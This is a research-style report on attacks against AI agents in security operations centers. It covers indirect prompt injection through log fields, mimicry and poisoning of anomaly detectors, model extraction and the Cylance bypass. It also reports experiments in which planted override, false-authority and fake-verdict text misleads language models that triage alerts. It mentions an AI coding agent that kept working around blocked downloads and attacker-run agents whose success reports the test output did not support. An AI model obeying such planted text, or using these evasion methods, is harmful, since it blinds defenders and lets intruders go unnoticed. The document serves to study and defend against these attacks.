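# Attacks on the AI agents used in enterprise security

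## How AI agents are used in security operations and where attackers can reach them

Attacks on the AI agents used in enterprise security are attempts to mislead, stall or take over the AI tools that companies use to defend their computers. These tools sort alerts, summarize logs, examine suspicious files and sometimes respond to threats. This work requires them to read material that attackers wrote, because the log of an attempted break-in records what the intruder sent. An attacker who suspects that a language model reads the logs can add text aimed at the model to the data they send to the target machine.

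This report covers only attacks on the AI agents used in enterprise security. Coding and email assistants share many of the same weaknesses, but evidence from them is relevant here only where security teams use the same tools or connecting software. Criminals' use of AI to write malware or run intrusions is a separate topic.

### What a security operations center does

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organization's computers for attacks and respond to them. The team works from telemetry, the logs, alerts and other records that security tools collect. Its most basic job is triage, deciding which alerts or files are dangerous and which ones the team can close.

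Most security operations work starts when a tool raises an alert. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, and asked what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from software on individual computers were the most common answer (86%), followed by automated alerts from the central log system (78%) and reports from users (77%). Only 63% named evidence that staff had found by searching for intruders. An attacker who can get an alert closed therefore has a fair chance of avoiding an investigation.

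Three kinds of software handle most of the routine work in security operations. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers telemetry in one place and raises alerts from it. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the SIEM compares incoming records with a baseline, a learned or predefined picture of normal activity, and applies rules and filters to pick out deviations. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches individual computers and can cut an infected one off from the network. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs "playbooks", fixed sequences of steps that the team writes in advance for particular events. A playbook might quarantine a machine, block some network traffic or revoke a user's credentials.

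All of this produces far more alerts than people can read. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises each receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep up, and that nearly half of alerts go unexamined in many organizations. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites a survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organizations said they fully investigate every alert. The survey was by Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigators and so has an obvious interest in the result, but its figure for uninvestigated alerts is similar to Fuchs's. This backlog explains why security teams have been willing to let AI read alerts for them.

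### Three uses of AI

"AI" in a SOC can mean three rather different things, and an attacker has to approach each of them differently.

Statistical detectors are the oldest type. They learn a baseline from past activity and score new activity by how far it departs from that baseline. A login at an odd hour would score high, as would a computer that suddenly sends out gigabytes of data. These detectors mostly work on counts, times and sizes, so planting a sentence in a log field does not affect them. An attacker has to work through the activity being measured instead. One way is probing, which is sending harmless or low-risk activity to learn how the defender's systems respond. Another is blending, which is shaping malicious activity to resemble what the defender treats as normal.

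Language models that label or summarize alerts can read sentences. The SOC gives the model a batch of log entries, and the model returns a verdict on each, a summary of the incident, or advice about what to do. The model has no tools and changes nothing by itself, so a person or another program decides what to do with its output.

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as database queries or commands, to carry out a task. An orchestration layer is the software that gives agents their instructions, data, tools, memory and credentials, and passes work between them. In Microsoft's description of its Security Copilot, the orchestrator plans how to handle a user's request with the capabilities it has available, then collects data through plugins that connect it to other security products. The language model uses the results to write an answer. *The Road to Agentic AI*, a Trend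 Micro study by Ciancaglini, Balduzzi and colleagues, divides the orchestration layer into more parts. A planning manager sets the workflow and the condition for stopping. A reasoning engine, usually a language model, turns the request into steps and revises them as results come in. Short-term memory holds the current session, and long-term memory carries information across the whole application. Tools increasingly connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data.

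That revision step is the important difference between an agent and a summarizer. An agent decides what to do next based partly on what it has just read, and in a SOC much of that material came from the intruder.

### One blocked request, step by step

Suppose an outsider sends a request to a company's public website. The request attempts SQL injection, a well-known attack in which text typed into a web form or address runs as a command on the site's database. It also includes a user-agent field, which normally names the visitor's browser but can hold any text the sender chooses. This sender has written a sentence there addressed to whatever AI model may later read the log.

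An attacker needs no access to the company to do this. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) assume an attacker who has no credentials, no foothold in the network and no way to alter the logs afterward, and who knows that a language model is in use somewhere but has never seen its instructions. They list the fields this attacker controls: the user agent, the web address requested, the content of the request, the domain names looked up, and the usernames tried at a login page. Logs routinely record all of these.

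The company's web firewall recognizes the database trick and blocks the request before it reaches the website, but it also writes a log entry. According to AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic*, the reference for Amazon's web firewall, an entry contains the action taken, the sender's network address, the web address requested, its query string and the list of headers, including the user agent. AWS's *Log examples for protection pack (web ACL) traffic* includes an entry for a request blocked as SQL injection, which still contains the user agent and the full text of the header that triggered the rule. The log has no field for the request body, but fragments of the body that matched a rule can also appear in it.

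When a firewall blocks a request, the request doesn't reach the website, but its text stays in the record. Investigators need that text as evidence of what the attacker sent.

Next, the SIEM takes in the entry. It maps the field names used by different products onto a common set and aligns their timestamps. It also protects stored logs from tampering, because intruders often try to delete their traces, but this protection preserves the planted sentence too. Real pipelines shorten and reformat some fields. Pandey and Bhujang, who used synthetic logs, acknowledge that this could help or hurt an attacker. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour, a Salesforce researcher, at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, catalogs the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tests whether text in them reaches the agents built on top of it.

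Some hours later, an analyst asks the AI assistant about suspicious activity overnight. The orchestration layer searches the stored logs and picks out entries that look relevant. This search is an obstacle for the attacker. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a log summarizer with instructions hidden in the user-agent field, and the attack failed whenever the search missed the planted entry, because the model never saw it. An attacker can improve the odds by writing an entry that resembles what analysts ask about. The firewall may also improve the attacker's odds by flagging the request as an attack, since an analyst is likely to want flagged requests summarized.

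Finally, the orchestration layer assembles the prompt, combining the operator's standing instructions, then the analyst's question, then the log entries into a single text for the model. If the model treats the sentence in the user-agent field as an instruction, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in data it reads. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that researchers at the startup Tenet used this route in a proof of concept (a working demonstration without a real victim), starting with a blocked request and reaching an agent with the power to act.

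### Why the model has no firm boundary

SQL injection is a similar problem, in which data runs as an instruction, and it has a proper fix. With a parameterized query, the program sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model processes everything in its prompt the same way, by predicting the next token (a small piece of text) from all the text so far. Developers can put log entries between markers, tell the model that everything inside is untrusted, and train it to prioritize the operator's instructions. Each of these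 measures makes the model less likely to follow planted text. But they all work by shifting the model's predictions, and the attacker's text in the same prompt also shifts those predictions.

David C therefore prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and expects that the flaw may never be fully mitigated. That forecast may not hold, since the technology changes quickly, and models do often ignore planted text, including crude commands to forget their instructions. Even a defense that usually works is worrying for a SOC, though, because an attacker can send another request with very little effort.

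### What the attacker can gain

Seymour names four things an attacker can get by this route: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and tool calls the attacker directs. How much harm each one does depends on the agent's permissions, though not always the most obvious ones.

The simplest result of a successful attack is a suppressed finding. The model labels malicious activity harmless, leaves it out of a summary or recommends doing nothing. Pandey and Bhujang, who study only systems without tools, argue that a suppressed finding alone can delay containment or mislead a human analyst. Taking tools away from the agent does not prevent this. The effect depends on whether the agent's verdict closes the alert. If the verdict only adds a comment, the alert stays in the queue and someone may still open it.

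A fooled AI can leave the company worse off than before, even though half of all alerts go unread anyway. It may make no difference for a randomly chosen alert, but the attacker's alert isn't randomly chosen. Once an AI has marked that alert as investigated, a person has less reason to go back to it than to one nobody has touched.

Attackers can use an agent to give defenders a false lead. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, the planted text was meant to make the summarizer list the attacker's email address as the incident contact, so that an analyst, or a ticketing system fed by the summary, would send the details to the attacker. How far such an error spreads depends on where the agent can write. Output that goes to one analyst's screen misleads only that analyst, but an agent with write access to tickets and dashboards spreads the error to people who never saw the original log.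 An agent that saves its conclusions to long-term memory could also repeat the error in later investigations.

An attacker may also be satisfied if the analysis never finishes. Ciancaglini and colleagues describe how this could happen in the orchestration layer. Every agent workflow needs a stopping condition, and injected text or tampered memory can interfere with it, so that agents keep calling other agents until they use up the available computing power. This is a threat model based on how such systems are built, and they report no incident. An agent that cannot start other agents can waste only its own computing budget. What the system does with an unfinished alert matters more. Passing it to a person takes some time, while dropping it gives the attacker the same result as a suppressed finding.

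The most serious outcome is that the agent takes an action the attacker chose, and this is also the outcome that permissions limit most directly. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent can only query logs, the attacker can at most read data in the SIEM, and still needs a way to get it out. If the agent is also connected to response tools, the attacker could use it to isolate computers, revoke credentials and change what the firewall blocks. These are normal defensive measures, but they do damage when aimed at the wrong target. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake ordinary behavior for an attack, isolate it and disrupt the business. An attacker who controls the agent could cause the same disruption on purpose, or have his own address removed from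 the blocklist.

### How many teams use such agents, and how many let them act alone

Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The 43% figure suggests that many organizations could not say exactly which logs end up in which model. SANS's *Poisoned Wells and Pure Springs* (2026), a separate survey of 536 practitioners and 57 security chiefs, found that active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year.

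Figures for agents in particular are much less consistent.

| Survey, 2026 | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint, in Palmer | Actively use agentic AI | 25% |
| Flashpoint, in Palmer | Run a pilot | 20% |
| Strike48 | Have agents in production for at least one use | 36% |
| Dropzone AI, in Kelly | Use AI for autonomous investigations | 39% |
| Darktrace | Have agentic AI among their security tools | 67% |

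All four companies sell security products, and their questions differ. The Flashpoint numbers come from Palmer's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (2026), which presents them as covering cyber defense in general. Sandle's *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (2026) says they concern threat intelligence, the narrower work of studying attackers and their methods. Strike48 required only one use in production, and 46% of its respondents said they were still researching and evaluating options. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is the outlier, and Darktrace suspects that some respondents misidentify the kinds of AI they own, since executives and managers reported above-average use of every type. Together, the surveys suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of security teams run agents for real work and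 that many more are experimenting.

What a hijacked agent could do varies widely with its job. Palmer lists looking up information and ranking alerts among the less risky jobs. Some teams also let agents block network addresses and update blocklists, which is riskier.

The best available figures on autonomy again come from Darktrace's survey, in which 14% of respondents said AI in their SOC can act independently, including taking some steps to fix a problem. Another 70% said it can act with human approval, and 13% said it only makes recommendations. Chief information security officers reported independent action more often (18%) than threat analysts (9%), who presumably work more closely with the tools. Lack of trust seems to be the main reason organizations limit autonomy. In Darktrace's survey, 74% said they are limiting AI's autonomy until its output is easier to explain, and 52% of Strike48's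 respondents said they don't trust the output enough to let agents act alone.

An attacker who wants an agent to take some action will therefore usually have to get past a person first. How well this protects against attacks depends on what the person reads before approving the action. An analyst who opens the original log entry has a decent chance of noticing a sentence that no browser would send, but the attacker may already have shaped the agent's summary. Analysts who face 3,000 alerts a day use the agent so that they can read only the summary.

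## Probing a detector and blending into what it treats as normal

An AI agent can triage only the alerts that reach it, and many of those come from detectors that compare activity with a baseline. If an attacker's activity stays close enough to the baseline, the detector raises no alert, so the agent has nothing to read and the attacker doesn't need indirect prompt injection.

Researchers worked out how to probe a detector and blend into what it treats as normal long before security teams had language models. Much of the evidence is therefore old and comes from simpler detectors than those on sale today, but the basic problem hasn't changed.

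### Mimicking a normal program

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies detectors that watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or starts another program. During a learning phase, a detector records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes while it is not under attack. Afterward, the detector counts runs that are not in its records. A hijacked mail program might write to a file, wait for a network connection and then start a new process. Mail programs rarely do those things in a row, so several of the runs would be new.

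In a mimicry attack, an intruder who already controls a program pads the malicious system calls with harmless ones until every six consecutive calls match a sequence the detector has recorded as normal. Padding was easy because an attacker can make nearly any system call do nothing, and the detectors of the time did not check whether a call had succeeded.

Wagner and Soto also showed how to calculate whether a particular attack can evade a detector. They compared the set of call sequences that the detector accepts with the set that achieves the attacker's goal, including all the padded versions. The detector will miss any sequence that is in both sets. Finite-state machines, simple models that step from one state to the next as each call arrives, can represent both sets, so a program can search for an overlap, which took Wagner and Soto's program less than a second.

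They tried this on pH, a research detector whose source code was available. They trained it for two days on a file-transfer server and checked that it caught a known attack. Their first search for a version that pH would miss failed because three of the attack's calls could not fit into any sequence that pH accepted. They then changed the attack to add a secret administrator account instead of opening an interactive session. After a few hours of work with the search program, they found a sequence that produced no mismatches.

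Wagner and Soto used a separate tool to check the finished attack sequence against the detector's learned records, but never ran the attack against a protected machine. They tested one attack on one server with one detector. They also assumed that the attacker knows roughly what the detector has recorded, arguing that the same software behaves much the same way everywhere. They say their work shows that the risk exists but not how large it is. The failed first search is useful evidence for defenders because a narrow baseline forced the attackers to give up part of what they wanted.

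### Shifting the baseline

Mimicry leaves the detector's baseline unchanged. An attacker with more time can instead use poisoning, which means feeding the detector misleading activity while it learns.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this on a detector for large backbone networks. The detector measures the traffic on every link at five-minute intervals and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation. It splits each new measurement y into a part that these patterns explain and a remainder r, and raises an alarm if the squared size of the remainder, ‖r‖², exceeds a threshold. Because traffic changes over time, the operator retrains the detector every week.

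The attacker in this study wants to send a flood of traffic along one route without setting off the alarm. During the week before, they add traffic to that route, with larger additions when it is already busy. This makes the route's traffic vary more, so PCA begins to treat variation along that route as one of the usual patterns. When the flood comes, PCA counts much of it as part of those patterns, and the unexplained remainder stays small.

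Rubinstein and colleagues simulated these attacks on recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After a week of poisoning that raised average link traffic by 10%, it missed 28%. The attacker in this simulation could see only the current traffic on the link they controlled. With the same 10% increase, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, got 38% of floods past the detector. Nobody has that knowledge, and the researchers included this case only to find the upper limit.

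A slower version of the attack worked better with less added traffic. If the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks. Achieving the same result in one week required an increase of about 18%. Before each retraining, the detector discarded anything it had flagged, but under the slower schedules this removed only about 5% of the added traffic.

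These multi-week results come from artificial data. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector performed inconsistently from week to week, even with no attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady artificial traffic is the easy case for the detector, so a failure there is good evidence of a weakness. That seems right, but nobody has shown the slow attack working against the noise of a real network. The attacker also needs control of a router or of customers' machines at the right entry point.

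*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), reported that increasing the number of patterns the detector used gave no useful protection against poisoning. Poisoning had little effect on a version that replaced the ordinary measure of variation with one based on medians, which a modest number of extreme values can't move very far.

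Later detectors often use neural networks, which may be harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors built on autoencoders in industrial control systems. An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal readings, and the detector flags readings that the autoencoder reproduces badly. Kravchik and Shabtai got an attack past such a detector by poisoning it, but they judged these detectors more robust than those in other fields.

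### A worked example

To illustrate the arithmetic of slow poisoning, suppose a detector learns a single number, the baseline b for the data leaving one server each day. The server normally sends 100 gigabytes a day, so b starts at 100. The detector raises an alert when a day's traffic x exceeds 1.5b, which is initially 150 gigabytes. Every night it updates the baseline to b' = 0.9b + 0.1x.

An intruder who keeps total traffic at the limit makes x equal to 1.5b each day. The new baseline is 0.9b + 0.15b = 1.05b, a rise of 5% a day. After 15 days the baseline is 100 × 1.05¹⁵, or about 208 gigabytes, and the limit is about 312 gigabytes. A day with 300 gigabytes of traffic would have caused an alert at the start but no longer does.

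More generally, if the update gives each day's traffic a weight of a, and the alert limit is k times the baseline, an attacker can multiply the baseline by 1 + a(k − 1) every day. This factor is greater than 1 for any k above 1, so the baseline keeps growing for as long as the attack continues.

| Update rule | Limit at the start | Limit after 15 days at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.1 on each day's traffic | 150 | 312 |
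| Same, with a fixed ceiling of 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Weight of 0.01 | 150 | 162 |
| Weight of 0.1, but a person must approve any baseline above 110 | 150 | at most 165 without approval |

Of these changes, only the fixed ceiling stops the growth by itself. The intruder reaches 200 after six days and can't go further. But the company's legitimate traffic may also grow past 200, and then the detector raises an alert every day until somebody changes the ceiling.

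A slower update delays the intruder but doesn't stop them. With a weight of 0.01, the baseline grows 0.5% a day, and the intruder needs about 147 days to raise the limit to 312. The slower detector also takes longer to adjust when the company adds something like a new nightly backup, so it produces more false alarms in the meantime.

Human review works if the reviewer compares the new baseline with a sufficiently old one. A reviewer who compares it only with yesterday's sees a 5% rise, which looks like ordinary growth, and misses that it has doubled since last month.

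This intruder has an easier job than a real one would, because they know the baseline exactly and the server's other traffic never varies. In practice, an unusually busy day could push the total over the limit and expose them. They also may not need to move the baseline. A thief taking only 50 extra gigabytes a day can stay at the original limit indefinitely, while someone planning a single large transfer or a flood has more reason to raise it first.

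### Learning a detector by querying it

All these methods work better if the attacker knows how the detector decides. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider can sometimes copy a model just by sending it inputs and recording the answers.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. If the service returns p, the attacker can recover the total by calculating ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query then gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. For example, three queries would normally be enough for a model that scores logins by the hour and the number of failed attempts.

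Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, as stand-ins for a victim's models, and then copied them by sending queries. Copying a logistic regression on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The hardest target, a decision tree on BigML, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Copying was still possible when the service returned only a label, without probabilities, but it took up to 100 times as many queries for some models. They say an attacker could use such a copy to evade malware and network detectors.

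A company's own detector is a harder target because outsiders don't receive its scores. They usually see only side effects, such as a blocked connection or a locked account. But anyone can buy a commercial security product and run it as often as they like.

In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber demonstrated this on Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. Its report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), describes how the product's detailed log gave every file a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). The researchers found a way to run the scoring component separately and studied the roughly 7,000 features it used, many of which depended on text inside the file. The product also had a list of trusted program families, including a popular video game, and the researchers guessed that the model might favor text from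 that game.

Adding some of the game's text to a well-known password-stealing tool raised its score from −852 to +999 without changing how the tool worked. In a larger test, 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed as benign.

According to SC Media, Cylance objected to the researchers' description of this as a "universal bypass". Cylance's own tests found a lower success rate of 50%, which would still be useful to an attacker who can try several files. The company released a fix on July 21, three days after Skylight published its findings. In September, Skylight reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and said it had been unable to check the business edition.

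In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center expected the underlying weakness to remain after the fix. Cylance had removed the features most open to tampering, but CERT thought the remaining ones "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and that the same method would probably work on other products. CERT based these predictions partly on attacks against image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether file structure makes tampering harder. The Cylance bypass is still much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments, because it worked on a product that companies relied on and anyone could have used it without rewriting their malware.

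### The claim that attackers study the defenders

In the March 2026 CyberScoop article *How ‘silent probing’ can make your security playbook a liability*, Dimitrios Bougioukas, who runs training at the cybersecurity company Hack The Box, argues that sophisticated attackers now use AI to probe an organization's whole security team. He says they spend weeks or months measuring how the team responds to small provocations. They learn what triggers an alert, how fast the team reacts, which alerts it ignores and when its shifts are thinly staffed, then plan the real attack around those habits.

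The article describes no actual case and gives no counts, so the claim is an expert's assertion. Hack The Box also sells training, and the article recommends hands-on simulations. The claim may still be right, but a security team can't use it to estimate how likely such a campaign is.

Parts of this attack are technically plausible. An attacker who tries a stolen password and finds the account locked eleven minutes later has learned roughly how long the defense takes to respond. Repeating the test at night and on weekends could show whether the delay changes. Automated response may make this easier, because software that always reacts the same way after the same delay is more consistent than a person.

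It's much harder to learn which alerts a team ignores. If nothing happens after a test, the detector may have missed it, an analyst may have closed the alert, or the team may have noticed and decided to watch. An outsider can't tell which. An attacker who can already read the team's messages or ticketing system could, but someone with that much access has little need to probe.

Organizations could test some of this on themselves. In early 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran an unannounced exercise against a federal agency. CISA staff imitated a state-backed intruder and measured how long such an intruder could stay in the network. Testers in a similar exercise could record how much they learn about alert limits and response times, which would be better evidence than the article offers.

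### Testing on a private copy

The best-documented recent case of attackers testing a detector with AI took place on machines the attacker controlled. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, from the security company Sophos, describes an attacker who used AI agents to develop malware and test it against endpoint products. The attacker set up several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a real one. One had Sophos's endpoint software, another had CrowdStrike's, and a third had neither and served as a control. Agents read published research on evasion, tried the techniques and reported the results, which people reviewed to decide what to change.

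The project produced nearly 80 software modules that tested more than 70 techniques. The agents reported a high failure rate at first and almost complete success later. Sophos found that the test output did not necessarily support the later reports, and could not explain the discrepancy. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the same attacker went on to deploy ransomware and steal data, and that the agents had cut weeks of trial and error to days.

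An attacker with a private copy of the product can fail hundreds of times without alerting the eventual victim, and can see which files the product blocks. The copy contains nothing about the victim's normal traffic, custom rules or staff. Testing against the live victim could reveal those things, but each attempt leaves a record in the victim's telemetry.

Private testing also carries some risk of discovery, because a copy of the detector that stays connected to the vendor can report the attacker's experiments. Sophos noticed this attacker because an unfamiliar device had registered under a customer's account and set off alerts for malicious files in a test folder.

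The case shows that criminals use AI agents to test endpoint products systematically. It doesn't establish that they beat an AI detector, because endpoint products combine several detection methods and Sophos doesn't break down the results by method. It also doesn't show how common the practice is. Sophos could examine this operation only because the attacker left the whole framework on a device Sophos could inspect. Sophos says that telemetry often doesn't reveal AI assistance in an attack, and that the true frequency is probably higher than any vendor can document. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers rarely do this.

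### Intrusions that look like ordinary work

Many intruders avoid detection in a simpler way, by logging in. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. The intruders used valid credentials, normal login processes and connections between cloud services that the victims had already approved. Abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of cloud incidents.

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is hard for a detector to spot. When an administrator opens a remote session to a server at ten in the morning, the log records the account, the time, the two computers and the tool. An intruder with that administrator's password can produce the same entry, because the log doesn't record who is at the keyboard or what they intend. A hijacked AI agent is similarly hard to spot when every step it takes is authorized.

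Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when intrusions are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 logins a day and one of them is an intruder's. A detector that flags 90% of intruders' logins and 1% of legitimate ones will produce about 100 false alerts a day and, on most days, one true one. The security team can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but intruders who behave like employees are among the first the detector will then miss.

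Detectors can also use other evidence, such as an account connecting from a new country or opening files that its owner has never needed. An intruder who knows the owner's habits can avoid some of these signs, but learning those habits takes time that many criminals don't spend. CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders needed an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. That leaves little time inside the network to study what is normal there, although they could have gathered information beforehand.

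The 82% figure doesn't show that attackers have learned to fool AI detectors. Valid accounts also get past traditional antivirus software, firewalls and human guards, and a working password lets an intruder in without writing malware. CrowdStrike does not say that the intruders were trying to evade an AI detector. The figure is also a share of what CrowdStrike detected, so it doesn't show how many intruders went undetected.

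Some attempts to blend in seem to be aimed at people. In an intrusion that Airbus Protect (2026) investigated, the attackers moved between computers by remote desktop, an ordinary administration tool, and created a powerful account whose name suggested a backup service. The name would not affect a detector that counts logins and bytes, but it could reassure an administrator who skims a list of accounts, and perhaps a language model that reads the same list. The attackers also used a well-known password-stealing tool and left one of their own configuration files behind, so they were not blending in very carefully.

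Meanwhile, ordinary activity has started to look more like an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of telemetry from June 2026 and found that AI coding agents were triggering rules written for intruders. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity, measured by the number of machines affected. One agent tried to install Python from its official website. When Sophos blocked its first download method, the agent tried variations and then switched to another tool that intruders also favor. Such persistence used to help analysts distinguish a human intruder from a simple script.

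Sophos has adjusted one old rule because coding agents kept triggering it by accident. It calls the overall shift small so far and plans to keep blocking the riskier behavior, whoever is responsible. But each exception for coding agents could also cover an intruder who imitates one or takes over a developer's computer that is already running one.

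## Experiments on AI tools that judge and summarize alerts

When a detector raises an alert, a language model may read it before a person does. Researchers have tested what happens when the records behind the alert contain text that an attacker wrote to influence the model. Most of the tools in these experiments only label alerts, summarize them or give advice, so the attacker tries to make them misjudge the alert.

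### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 synthetic log entries for each test, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious entries recorded attacks such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and data smuggled out through domain-name lookups. They added text to one field in each malicious entry, chosen at random from the fields an outside attacker could control. Gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read the logs.

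They tried four kinds of text:

- A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
- A false claim of authority pretends to come from someone such as the head of the security team, who has supposedly approved the entry.
- Imitated structure copies the formatting around a log entry. It includes a fake marker for the end of the log, followed by a fake final verdict.
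- Fake encoding is a direct override with a prefix that makes it look like encoded data.

The model had to label each entry, summarize it or recommend a response. These are the results without defenses:

| Planted text | Malicious entries labeled benign | Summaries corrupted | Advice not to act or escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
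| Imitated structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Fake encoding | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A summary counted as corrupted if it followed the planted text, left out the attack or called the activity harmless despite contrary evidence in the log. The main results have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 34% and 39% means little, while the difference between 17% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

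Because the tests changed only the planted text and the task, they are good evidence that the text caused the failures. Pandey and Bhujang report no run without planted text, but the fake encoding is nearly as good a control. The model handled every entry with fake encoding correctly in all three tasks, so it could recognize the attacks.

### How a summary fails without saying "benign"

A program can easily check a label, which is one word from a short list, but a summary can mislead in many more ways. If a log entry records a database attack on a company's search page, for example, a corrupted summary might state that a visitor's search contained unusual characters and that the site stayed online. Both statements could be true, and the word "benign" never appears, but an analyst who reads the summary has no reason to open the log.

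Most of the failed summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test left out the attack, described it more mildly or concluded that no action was needed. Imitated structure corrupted 96% of the undefended summaries, but none of them had an explicit benign label. A monitor that checks only for benign labels on serious alerts would have missed nearly all of the failed summaries.

The one failed summary printed in the paper complicates this result slightly. It describes a SQL injection as routine traffic and says the entry "has been classified as benign", so a simple search for the word "benign" would have caught it. The paper presumably reports zero because it counted only formal labels, not the wording of sentences. A word search still can't catch a summary that leaves the attack out.

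Pandey and Bhujang suggest that summaries are more vulnerable than labels because the model has to decide which evidence matters and how to describe it. A fake verdict after a fake end-of-log marker may then pass for a conclusion someone has already reached. This seems plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. The scoring may also explain part of the 79-point gap, since a summary could fail in several ways and a label in only one. It can't explain the whole gap, because they also counted partial downgrades of labels and found them in fewer than 8% of cases.

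A summary can also report an attack but get an important detail wrong. In a proof of concept from the security company LevelBlue, the attacker's text is meant to replace the source address in a summary of login records. An analyst who trusted the summary could block an innocent address and leave the attacker's unblocked.

### A simulated analyst that got it wrong

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst, a program that produces verdicts without a language model, so that others could rerun the tests without paying for one. They based its error rates on earlier research on prompt injection.

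The simulation predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious entries labeled benign when there were no defenses, but the real model labeled none of them benign. Its predicted success rate of 95% for imitated structure in undefended summaries was almost exactly right. Across all 48 combinations of text, task and defense, the predictions were off by an average of 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was only 0.22 for labeling, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for advice.

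Earlier research had found that literal overrides were strong attacks, but gpt-4o-mini did not fall for them when labeling. Its error rates may likewise be a poor guide to the models companies use now, because it was already an old model when the study came out in May 2026.

### More logs and more models

A study published two months later, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reported much higher success rates. It tested three production language models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The planted text served four goals: hiding the attacker's activity, creating false alarms, leaking information and taking over the model's output. Without defenses, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models, with a maximum of 88.2%.

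Pandey and Bhujang's average success rate without defenses was 26.6%. The later study's average was about three times the earlier one's, but the averages depend heavily on which attacks the researchers included, so they don't show that its models were three times as vulnerable. The lower average includes fake encoding, which never worked, and direct overrides, which rarely did. The attacker's goals also differed between the studies. In both, defenses lowered the success rate, but some attacks still worked.

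Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text across several log entries. A filter that examines one entry at a time never processes the complete instruction, but a model that reads the entries together can reconstruct it. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. In a working SOC, the attacker would also need the AI tool to retrieve all the pieces for the same question.

Planted text can be much less effective when the model reads many other entries. The Emerging Evaluations Project ran its summarizer 2,250 times with five small open models, and the attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall. When the logs contained ten entries and one held planted text, the success rate was 60.4%. With 50 entries it was zero, even though the search retrieved the planted entry every time. Repeating the planted entry reduced the success rate to 13.6% in the ten-entry test but raised it to 14.0% with 50 entries.

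This should give large companies little reassurance, because analysts often narrow an investigation to a handful of suspicious entries. The models were also small, and the attack had an unusual goal, which was to get the attacker's email address into the summary. Still, the result may partly explain why so many of Pandey and Bhujang's summaries failed, since their model processed each log entry separately, with no other entries to dilute the planted text.

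### Cover stories work better than commands

Newer models are good at ignoring crude commands planted in the evidence they read, but they are less reliable when the planted text offers an innocent explanation for that evidence.

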